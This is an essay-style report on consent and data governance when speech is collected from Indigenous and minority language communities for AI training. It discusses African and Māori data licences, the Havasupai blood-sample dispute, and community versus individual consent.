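Awa's people would not usually count as Indigenous under the Declaration, since Bambara is the most widely spoken language in Mali. Two African licences avoid this question by attaching conditions to the dataset, whether or not its speakers are Indigenous.

Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria led work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, whose Igbo name means roughly "build up the community". In 2025, African language researchers published the Esethu Framework, whose name means "ours", with its own licence and a corpus of isiXhosa speech.

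| Licence | Who gets easy terms | Who has to do more | Where the value goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Everyone | Nobody, beyond giving credit | Wherever users choose |
| Nwulite Obodo | Users in Africa and other developing countries | Users in wealthy countries, who have to offer a benefit in return | To the community behind the data, in money or in kind |
| Esethu | African organisations, including companies | Companies from elsewhere that want to use the data commercially | Into new datasets for African languages |
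| Kaitiakitanga | Those whose purposes fit Māori values | Everyone else, who may get no access | Back to Māori people |

Unlike Te Hiku, the African licences let most users have the data without having to convince anyone that they hold the right values. A student in Bamako could download an Esethu corpus and start work, while a large American company would have to pay. The licences therefore keep much of the benefit of openness for the people open data often fails to reach.

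If a company paid $20,000 for a corpus like RobotsMali's and the laboratory divided the money equally, each of the 512 speakers would get about $39. Spending the money on more recordings, as Esethu does, probably helps the language more. But a facilitator who tells Awa that companies will pay must also tell her that she may not receive any of the money.

Sorting users by place also creates awkward cases. A company whose founders and engineers all live in Lagos may have registered in Delaware to attract investors, and an American company can open a subsidiary in Nairobi. Whoever runs the licence will have to decide these cases, and a small university team may not have time.

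### Where the tools fail

A person reading a Library of Congress page can see the Passamaquoddy label, but a program that collects audio for training probably discards everything except the audio, including any licence printed on the page. A New Zealand government lab has tried to make conditions harder to lose by writing them into the image, report or video itself. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, it uses the Kaitiakitanga licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. A project could likewise state its terms aloud at the start of a sound file, but software that cuts recordings into two-second clips, as RobotsMali's did, would separate the terms from the rest of the recording.

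OpenAI could train on Māori speech without Te Hiku's archive. Its Whisper paper lists 1,381 hours of Māori in the training data, over four times as much as Te Hiku's competition produced, and OpenAI gathered its data from the internet. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to an essay that Te Hiku's staff wrote in response, which describes Whisper as a case study in colonisation. The station's guardianship covers only the data it holds, and other people had already put a great deal of spoken Māori online.

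Enforcing a licence also requires a legal right, usually copyright, and someone who can detect a breach, prove it and pay a lawyer, possibly in another country. Many courts would say the copyright belongs to whoever made the recording, so the speakers might have no case of their own. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, in the cases before them, that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, which requires no permission. If other courts extend this to speech, a licence may not bind a company that trained on a copy without agreeing to the terms. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether anyone could enforce Te Hiku's licence, which no outside organisation had used by then.

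Te Hiku's strongest protection is therefore possession, which is consistent with OCAP. If a customer misuses the transcription service, the station can cut off access the same day without going to court. Under Nwulite Obodo and Esethu, people can download the files, so the data holders lose this protection and have to rely on law and goodwill.

FPIC has a different weakness. The Expert Mechanism notes that many states have never put it into national law. The Philippines did so in 1997. In Russia, some large mining companies follow similar rules voluntarily, while many smaller firms skip consultation. In most countries, a speech company that signs up speakers one by one without consulting the people as a whole may breach the international standard but break no domestic law.

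Collective control can also harm the people it protects. According to the station's history, communities sometimes lock knowledge away so carefully that their own members can't reach it or pass it on. SfTI Challenge's *Māori Data Futures Hui* (2019), the report of a meeting in Te Hiku's region, includes the view that sharing knowledge widely may protect it better than withholding it. The risk of losing knowledge this way is greatest where few speakers are left, because privacy doesn't protect a language that nobody can hear. Te Hiku tries to avoid this by giving its own people wide access while requiring outsiders to ask. This takes staff, and Te Hiku says its small team cannot respond to every request it receives about its licence.

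### What communities have gained

Te Hiku has the most concrete gains. Other Indigenous radio stations use its tools on their own recordings, learners get pronunciation feedback from a machine instead of in front of a class, and a Māori company is building a practice app on its service. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from the Māori data and reached about 70% accuracy in a related language with tens of hours of speech. None of this required an open release, so a community can keep its recordings and still get working technology. It is harder to tell whether the tools have led more people to speak Māori, and Te Hiku's own staff reported most of the successes.

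Few peoples could easily copy Te Hiku's approach. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises the Indigenous AI Network, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that most communities are too small to have the kind of luck that helped Te Hiku, such as a Māori data scientist volunteering after reading about the project on social media. The Makah language, from the Pacific coast of North America, has only about a dozen speakers left. Bambara has millions, but a station in Bougouni would still need servers, engineers and a steady income.

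Colombia and Brazil ran free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) processes for recent censuses, which shows that a government can consult many peoples about data at once. A census collects facts about people rather than their voices, but seeking consent for AI training data would involve much the same meetings and interpreters.

### Data commons in 2026

In a data commons, a community jointly decides who may use its data and on what terms. In 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, launched an incubator for Indigenous data commons. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of workshops, mentoring and technical advice, ending in a showcase where teams present their proposals to possible funders. An earlier contest from the same programme gave two winners $100,000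 each for data commons on disaster response and local decisions. Teams in the incubator will mainly produce proposals, so a team that finishes in 2027 will still have to raise the money to build its commons.

The organisers of the *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures* have tried to keep outsiders from speaking for communities. According to the application form, Indigenous experts judge the entries, and applicants who are not Indigenous need a trusted relationship with a community and a letter of support. But one accepted kind of evidence is vetting by an expert whom the steering committee recognises. Such vetting is much weaker than a decision by the community, and a reviewer who knows the region should ask for more.

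On 22 September the three organisers met Indigenous leaders, companies and researchers in New York. The conclusions, which UNESCO published a month later, call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of designing an AI system (AIthropology Lab, *Whose Knowledge?*, 2026). They are not binding, and the incubator will take only five or six groups. AIthropology Lab also notes that a technology company helped to convene a discussion about the terms on which companies may use the data. The organisers promise not to collect data about Indigenous communities through the incubator, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but Microsoft could still buy what the groups build.

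*Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports that Indigenous speakers at a GovLab webinar warned that a single model of governance would become a means of pressure from above. A commons for a language with a dozen speakers could be an agreement among three families, while Māori can work through tribes, trustees and a radio network.

At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place near Wellington, the technologist Amber Craig and others are working out how to get back data that outsiders have taken about their land and water, and how to store it on that land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Craig will hold a gathering there from 11 to 13 December to discuss this work.

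## Who may decide for a community, and what if a member disagrees?

Five tribes own Te Hiku Media, so it is fairly clear whom the station represents when it refuses a company. Awa's village has a chief, but he might welcome a project she dislikes or reject one she would like to join. To know what to do in either case, a project needs some account of why anyone other than Awa should have a say over her recording.

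### Why one person's yes may not be enough

A person's consent waives only their own rights, but data about one person often affect others. Geneticists ran into this problem first. In a small community, one member's genome allows inferences about everyone else, according to *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information*. The paper cites a complaint by Tsosie and colleagues that universities and hospitals recruit Indigenous people individually in cities without consulting their tribes. A speech project turned away by a village near Bougouni could do the same by recording Bambara speakers in Paris.

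Findings about a group can harm members who never took part in the study. *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research* (Mitchell and Happe, 2000) describes how geneticists in the 1990s searched samples that Jewish donors had given for screening for Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease. The geneticists announced that as many as 1% of Ashkenazi Jews carried a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Some science writers then reported that the group had a higher cancer risk, though no one had yet measured it. An insurer who believed them could have charged any Ashkenazi woman more, including one who had never given a sample.

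Recordings of speech reveal less about relatives, but a tool built from them works on everyone who speaks the language, including people who refused to take part. One person's recordings make little difference to the tool, so even if every Bambara speaker makes a sensible decision about her own recordings, the community can end up with a tool that most of them would have refused, such as one for searching their phone calls.

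Another argument for community consent is that a language belongs to all its speakers. Awa inherited Bambara, as Katipa inherited Māori, so perhaps she can't give it away alone. But while sharing a language gives each speaker a right to use it, a right to stop the others is much harder to derive. Awa doesn't need the chief's permission to teach Bambara to a foreigner, and a linguist doesn't need it to write a dictionary with her.

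The argument is stronger for material that particular people hold in trust, such as the songs of an initiation society, and for very small languages. Only about six people still speak Rengmitcha, so a project that records one of them, unlike one that records Awa, is recording a good part of the living language.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute over data from a whole people involves the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, most of whom live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a grant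 application to study schizophrenia in the tribe.

This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The court took most of its facts from an outside lawyer's investigation and, as the law required at that stage, viewed them in the light most favourable to the Havasupai. The facts were never decided at trial.

Researchers planning a diabetes study among the Havasupai sought permission from both the tribe and its members. They presented the study to the Tribal Council in March 1990, met with it several times and collected blood with its approval (Burger, 2009, *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe*). The Havasupai alleged that the researchers never mentioned any other purpose. About 100 members signed a form that allowed the researchers to study "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders" (Sterling, 2011,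 *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*). Most had not finished high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed that the blood was only for diabetes research. By the court's account, the team took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992. In return, 15 members attended some summer courses for free.

In November 1991 Markow reported that the members' genes varied too little to conclude that their diabetes was genetic. The university kept the samples. Researchers there and elsewhere used them for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

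Martin found out in 2002 and later complained to the university. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to a graduate student's dissertation defence and asked how the donors had given permission for the research. She did not get a clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation.

The donors' lawyers wrote that many donors had become afraid to go to the clinic or give blood for a diagnosis. People who had never given blood were also harmed. The papers on inbreeding and migration described the whole tribe, and the stored blood troubled the families of donors who had since died. Tilousi explained in *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples* (The State Press, 2010) that everything belonging to a dead person's body has to be buried with them, and that their passage to the next world is incomplete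 while a laboratory holds some of their blood.

The tribe demanded $50 million for itself and its members, but a federal court ruled that it could sue only on its own behalf. Another 52 people sued separately. A state judge ruled against both the tribe and the individuals because their notices of claim did not justify the sums they demanded, but the Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in 2008. The two sides settled in 2010. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the samples, a payment to the 41 remaining plaintiffs, and joint efforts to fund a clinic and a high school. The payment was $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The university had reportedly spent $1.7 million on its defence. Markow has denied any wrongdoing, and a federal judge had dismissed the claim that the researchers lacked informed consent.

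The researchers in the Havasupai case had the tribal council's agreement, although people often cite the case to show that researchers should ask the group as well as the individual. Nothing then held the researchers to the purpose the council had approved. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* points out that the consent form was broad enough to permit the later studies, and the university held the blood. The tribe could have prevented the reuse if each new study had needed its approval, or if it had stored the samples itself. Similarly, a chief who lets a facilitator into the village has not agreed to an open release, and he can't enforce any limit on it afterwards.

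The Havasupai could reasonably demand that nobody use their blood to study where their ancestors came from without asking. But they couldn't reasonably forbid anyone to conclude that those ancestors came from Asia, which a geneticist might do from other people's DNA. Bambara speakers could likewise object to a surveillance tool built from their voices, but they would have no similar complaint against a historian who published an unwelcome book about them.

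### Matching the protection to the community

Ten years before the settlement, Ezekiel Emanuel and the ethicist Charles Weijer had proposed a way to decide which communities researchers should ask. Their method, which Weijer (2000) summarises in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, has five steps:

1. List the characteristics of communities that matter for research.
2. Use them to sort communities into types.
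3. List the protections that researchers could offer.
4. Work out which characteristics a community must have for each protection to be possible.
5. Assign each type of community the protections that fit it.

Some communities should be both consulted and asked for consent, some only consulted, and some need no added protection. A community can consent only if somebody is entitled to consent on its behalf. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, which deals with trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, states that researchers may have to seek a community's consent when it has a legitimate political authority with the power to speak for its members. Even then, every member must consent individually.

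The Havasupai meet this condition because they have a council. Awa's village only partly meets it, because her chief has some authority over who holds meetings or works in the village but much less over a language that people speak in several countries.

The bioethicist Eric Juengst rejected collective consent for genetic research. Geneticists study demes, populations whose members mostly have children with one another. In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, Juengst (1998) argues that researchers can't identify a deme before a study begins, so they would have to ask a social group, such as a tribe, for consent instead. This would expose the group to a risk of stigma that its approval could not prevent. Asking a tribe about its genes encourages the belief that the tribe is a biological unit, which makes it easier for its neighbours to stereotype its members. In another 1998 article,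 which Mitchell and Happe quote, Juengst calls the protection that group consent offers "hollow rhetoric". He would rather have scientists warn individuals about the risk to their groups and let them protect the groups they care about.

Mitchell and Happe describe how Foster and colleagues, anthropologists at the University of Oklahoma, sought collective consent from two Native American communities for research on diabetes and prostate cancer. The researchers first surveyed how people in each community made health decisions, formally and informally, and then held public meetings open to every member. Both communities agreed, but only after negotiations in which the researchers changed how they drew and stored blood to respect religious beliefs, and accepted that any later study of the samples would need the tribe's permission. New community boards reviewed manuscripts before publication.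 Tribal leaders also used the discussions to stress that social and environmental causes mattered as much as genes, the opposite of what Juengst feared.

This answers the worry about stereotypes well, but not the point about borders, because both communities had clear memberships and people who could negotiate for them. Descendants living elsewhere, who shared the same genes, had no part in the agreement.

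Borders are as serious a problem for speech. Bambara has no sharp boundary with Maninka and Jula, which people speak in Guinea, Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso, so a recogniser trained on Awa's village would partly work on them too. No chief or ministry represents them all. The worry about stereotypes is weaker, because a language community is already a social group, but who belongs to it can still be contentious. In Bangladesh, Rashid kept the Telugu of Moulvibazar and the Telugu of Dhaka's Madrasi community as separate entries to preserve the social distinction between them. A project that asked one committee to speak for "the Telugu speakers" would erase that distinction.

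Juengst has not denied that research can harm groups. *Do Groups Have Moral Standing in Unregulated mHealth Research?* (2020), which Juengst co-wrote, argues that studies using people's phones celebrate individual empowerment at the expense of the groups those people belong to. The dispute is mainly about whether asking a group for permission protects it. Juengst may be right that it doesn't in genetic research, since a published finding about a tribe can't be taken back. But the holder of a speech corpus can refuse a particular user or purpose, so a group that controls access has a real decision to make.

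Leaders may also fail to represent their members, and a leader's refusal can exclude people who want to take part. These objections apply to speech as much as to genetics. The Navajo Nation, the government of one of the largest Native American peoples, stopped genetic research on its land in 2002. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* reports a survey of 690 Navajo people, 63% of whom did not know about the moratorium. That doesn't make the moratorium illegitimate, since most citizens of any country don't know most of its laws, but it does mean the moratorium can't count as evidence of what most people wanted.

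The survey also partly supports the leaders. People who knew about the moratorium were more willing to donate samples under certain conditions, including review and approval by community leaders, though this may be because they were better informed about research in general. The result still suggests that some people want to decide for themselves but also want someone to check the project first, so a leader's review can make it easier for them to agree.

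### What happens when researchers ask the leaders first

Malian malaria researchers with long experience of asking leaders for permission described their procedure in *Community Permission for Medical Research in Developing Countries* (Diallo, Doumbo and colleagues, 2005). The team studies the community, holds an introductory meeting and then formal meetings with its leaders, visits them personally, and meets traditional healers. It treats permission as something that can change over time, and seeks individual consent only after the community has given permission.

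These steps are sensible for a stranger and probably prevent many quarrels. They also give the leaders a stake in the project. A chief who has received the team at home and spoken for it in public may take refusals personally, and his neighbours will know this.

Some parents in the Malian malaria study seem to have thought that the leaders' authority continued after enrolment. Apart from those who said the village leaders had decided for them, 12 of 59 rural parents (20%) told Krosin and colleagues that they needed the village leader's permission to withdraw a child, compared with 5 of 85 (6%) in the suburb of Bamako. The numbers are small, but the difference is consistent with the chief having more authority in a village.

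Who consented for a child also differed between the two places. Nearly all the rural parents in the study were men, who farmed nearby and could attend as heads of household, though the mothers presumably knew their children just as well. In the suburb, 83% of those who consented were women, mainly because the men were at work in the city. A speech project that invites each village household to send someone would probably also get mostly men, and its recogniser would then work better for men than for women.

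*"The one who chases you away does not tell you go"* (2015), by Kamuya, Theobald and colleagues, examines two large community studies around Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast. It describes "silent refusals", in which people who couldn't refuse openly avoided taking part without ever saying no. Some did this to avoid conflict at home, and young women in particular wanted to appear to respect their elders' wishes. Others wanted to stay on friendly terms with the fieldworkers or keep the benefits of the study. If a young woman in Awa's village is always at the well when the facilitator calls, he should treat that as a refusal and stop calling.

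A project could ask the chief to announce at the first meeting that anyone may refuse and that he doesn't want to know who does. He loses nothing by saying this if he means it. If he won't say it, people in the village probably can't refuse freely, and the project should go elsewhere.

Committees may not represent the whole community either. Researchers on the HapMap Project, a large genomics project that included African populations, consulted community advisory groups. *Ethical and legal implications of whole genome and whole exome sequencing* argues that such groups should reflect the community's social and economic make-up, notes that researchers have little guidance on choosing members, and warns of "pseudo-community engagement". Choosing members by lot could still leave out small minorities. If a tenth of the village belongs to a minority, a random panel of 12 would include none of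 them 28% of the time. The project would do better to reserve places for the minority or meet them separately, as the researchers in Ghana did with women's groups.

Taiwanese law requires researchers who study the country's Indigenous peoples, about 2% of the population, to obtain the group's consent as well as each person's, according to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*. They also need the group's consent to publish the results. For speech data, the publication requirement is the more useful of the two, because releasing a corpus cannot be undone. A publication requirement would have given the Havasupai a chance to object before the migration papers appeared.

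### Four rules for one corpus

Suppose a project wants 25 speakers from each of 20 places in southern Mali and plans to release the recordings. It could follow any of four rules:

- **Individual consent only.** Each speaker decides, and leaders have no formal role.
- **Collective consent only.** The group decides through its own procedures, and its decision covers every member.
- **Both.** The group decides about the data and each speaker decides about her own voice. Either can refuse, and the group's refusal covers its members' recordings wherever the project makes them.
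- **Community permission, then individual choice.** Leaders or an assembly decide whether the project may come and approach people. They don't decide what members do with their own speech.

| Rule | Members say yes, leaders say no | Leaders say yes, Awa says no | No recognised body exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent only | The project records everyone who agrees | It leaves Awa out | It records everyone who agrees, and nobody considers the effect on the group |
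| Collective consent only | It records nobody | It may record Awa against her will | It can't start, unless it finds someone who claims to speak for the group |
| Both | It records nobody | It leaves Awa out | It can't start, unless it finds someone who claims to speak for the group |
| Community permission, then individual choice | It stays away, but may record a member who comes to it | It leaves Awa out | It has nobody to ask for permission, so it consults people and then asks individuals |

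Collective consent alone does not respect Awa's refusal. Even if the village assembly had voted fairly, with 60% in favour, a project that then picked 25 speakers at random would on average pick ten who had opposed it. A majority can decide to invite a project, but it can't waive Awa's rights over her own voice. The other three rules would exclude her, at least formally. However, her refusal covers only her own recording, and a neighbour may still mention her in theirs. Someone from the village should listen for such mentions before the recordings are released, as the Aboriginal English project planned.

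The rules differ most when members want to take part and the leaders object. If the project relies on individual consent alone, the facilitator works in the village against the chief's wishes, and the people who spoke to the facilitator still have to deal with the chief afterwards. They could lose favours, or land that the chief helps to allocate, and the project can't protect them from that.

Requiring both prevents this, but it gives the chief a veto over a subject on which he has no special standing. Awa may want to record her own thoughts on millet, in a language that people speak far beyond his village, so that a phone can understand her. If he refuses because the laboratory didn't offer him a fee, she loses that chance and only he benefits. Under community permission, the facilitator would leave the village but could still record Awa if she looked for him at the market in Bougouni.

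A dishonest project could exploit this by putting up a tent just outside the village and paying double. To prevent that, projects should not advertise to people from a village that has refused, and should pay any who take part the same as everyone else. A project should also find out why the leaders refused. If the elders are protecting the songs of an initiation society, their reason applies wherever someone sings them, so the project should not record those songs in Bougouni either. Because the project benefits if the elders' reasons are found weak, an ethics committee or another outsider should judge them.

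Requiring consent from both the community and the individual is the better rule for a people with a recognised right to govern its own data. The Havasupai council and Te Hiku's tribes have a say over who may visit and what others build from the data. That right would mean little if a company could bypass them by recording members in the nearest city. Tsosie and colleagues object to this kind of recruitment.

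A council's veto can harm members who disagree with it, though. A Havasupai mother whose son has schizophrenia, for example, might gladly give blood for research on it, but she can't take part unless she persuades the council to agree. At a minimum, the veto should be limited to what others do with pooled data. It should not prevent her from joining a trial that might treat her son, or prevent a man who is losing his speech from making a synthetic copy of his own voice for his own use.

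### Groups with nobody to ask

The Indigenous models assume a people with members, institutions and some claim to govern itself. Many people whom collectors want to record belong to groups that lack these. Such groups cannot give collective consent, but they can still be harmed, so Weijer and Emanuel's middle category, consultation without consent, fits them best.

Families who have moved from northern Mali and rent rooms in Bamako may have a hometown association, but many of them won't belong to it, and their landlord doesn't speak for them. A public meeting could expose people who would rather not reveal where they come from, and so could the common practice of asking one person to name others in the group. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* describes a study of HIV prevention among Roma men, in which researchers asked one man to identify the members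 of his social group and then approached them. He had no authority over the others, and nobody had asked them whether he could name them. A speech project could instead give one participant cards with a phone number to hand out, so that people who were interested could call.

Some Indian castes have councils, which are mostly male and can be harsh towards members who defy them. Maharashtra, the state where the Banjara community in Jalgaon lives, passed a law against social boycotts in 2016 because councils were using them to punish people. Giving such a council a veto over a project would strengthen the people whom a dissenting member has most reason to fear. In Mali, a chief from a farming family may have no standing to approve recordings of the griots' inherited stories, so the project should ask the griots themselves.

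Slum residents often have little in common beyond where they live. Landlords, party workers and charities may all offer to speak for them, and a hurried project team will be tempted to accept the first offer. Since the residents speak many languages, they have little common interest in any one corpus. They do share an interest in local effects, such as whether the police could use the recordings, and the team can ask them about these effects in several small meetings at different times of day.

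Some tea-garden workers in Bangladesh speak Sadri. Rashid's project held meetings to explain its work to both members and leaders of minority communities, which is the right audience. The manager of a tea estate can let a project onto the estate, but workers may find it hard to refuse him, and he has no claim to represent Sadri speakers.

Deaf people's situation is the closest to that of Indigenous peoples. They share a language that hearing people have often tried to suppress, and many countries have a national association that could negotiate for them. But its active members may be mostly city people who went to Deaf schools, while signers in a remote village may use a different sign language and never have heard of the association. Hearing relatives and interpreters often step in, but they have no better claim to decide than the landlord in Bamako. A project should consult the association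 about the sign language it represents and meet village signers separately, with a Deaf person leading the conversation. It should also ask each person individually, because signers in a small community will recognise one another's faces in any published video.

A group without leaders can also organise itself once something is at stake. In 1991 builders in Manhattan dug into an eighteenth-century African burial ground, and the excavation eventually uncovered more than 400 skeletons. Nobody held an office that represented the dead or their descendants, but according to Mitchell and Happe, local African Americans organised, protested at how the contractors treated the bones, and objected through allied scientists that the research did little more than test whether the dead were Black slaves. The work later moved to Howard University, a historically Black institution, under one of those scientists,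 Michael Blakey. A speech project can make it easier for a community to organise by announcing its plans on local radio some weeks before recording anyone, and by telling people where to object.

The main weakness of consultation is that it leaves the final decision with the project. A collector can hold six meetings, hear the same objection at every one and go ahead anyway. Someone from outside the project should therefore take notes, and an ethics committee should see the objections and the project's answers before recording begins. If most people at the meetings opposed the release, the committee should at most let the project train its own speech recogniser on recordings of those who agreed, and should require it to keep the recordings off the internet.
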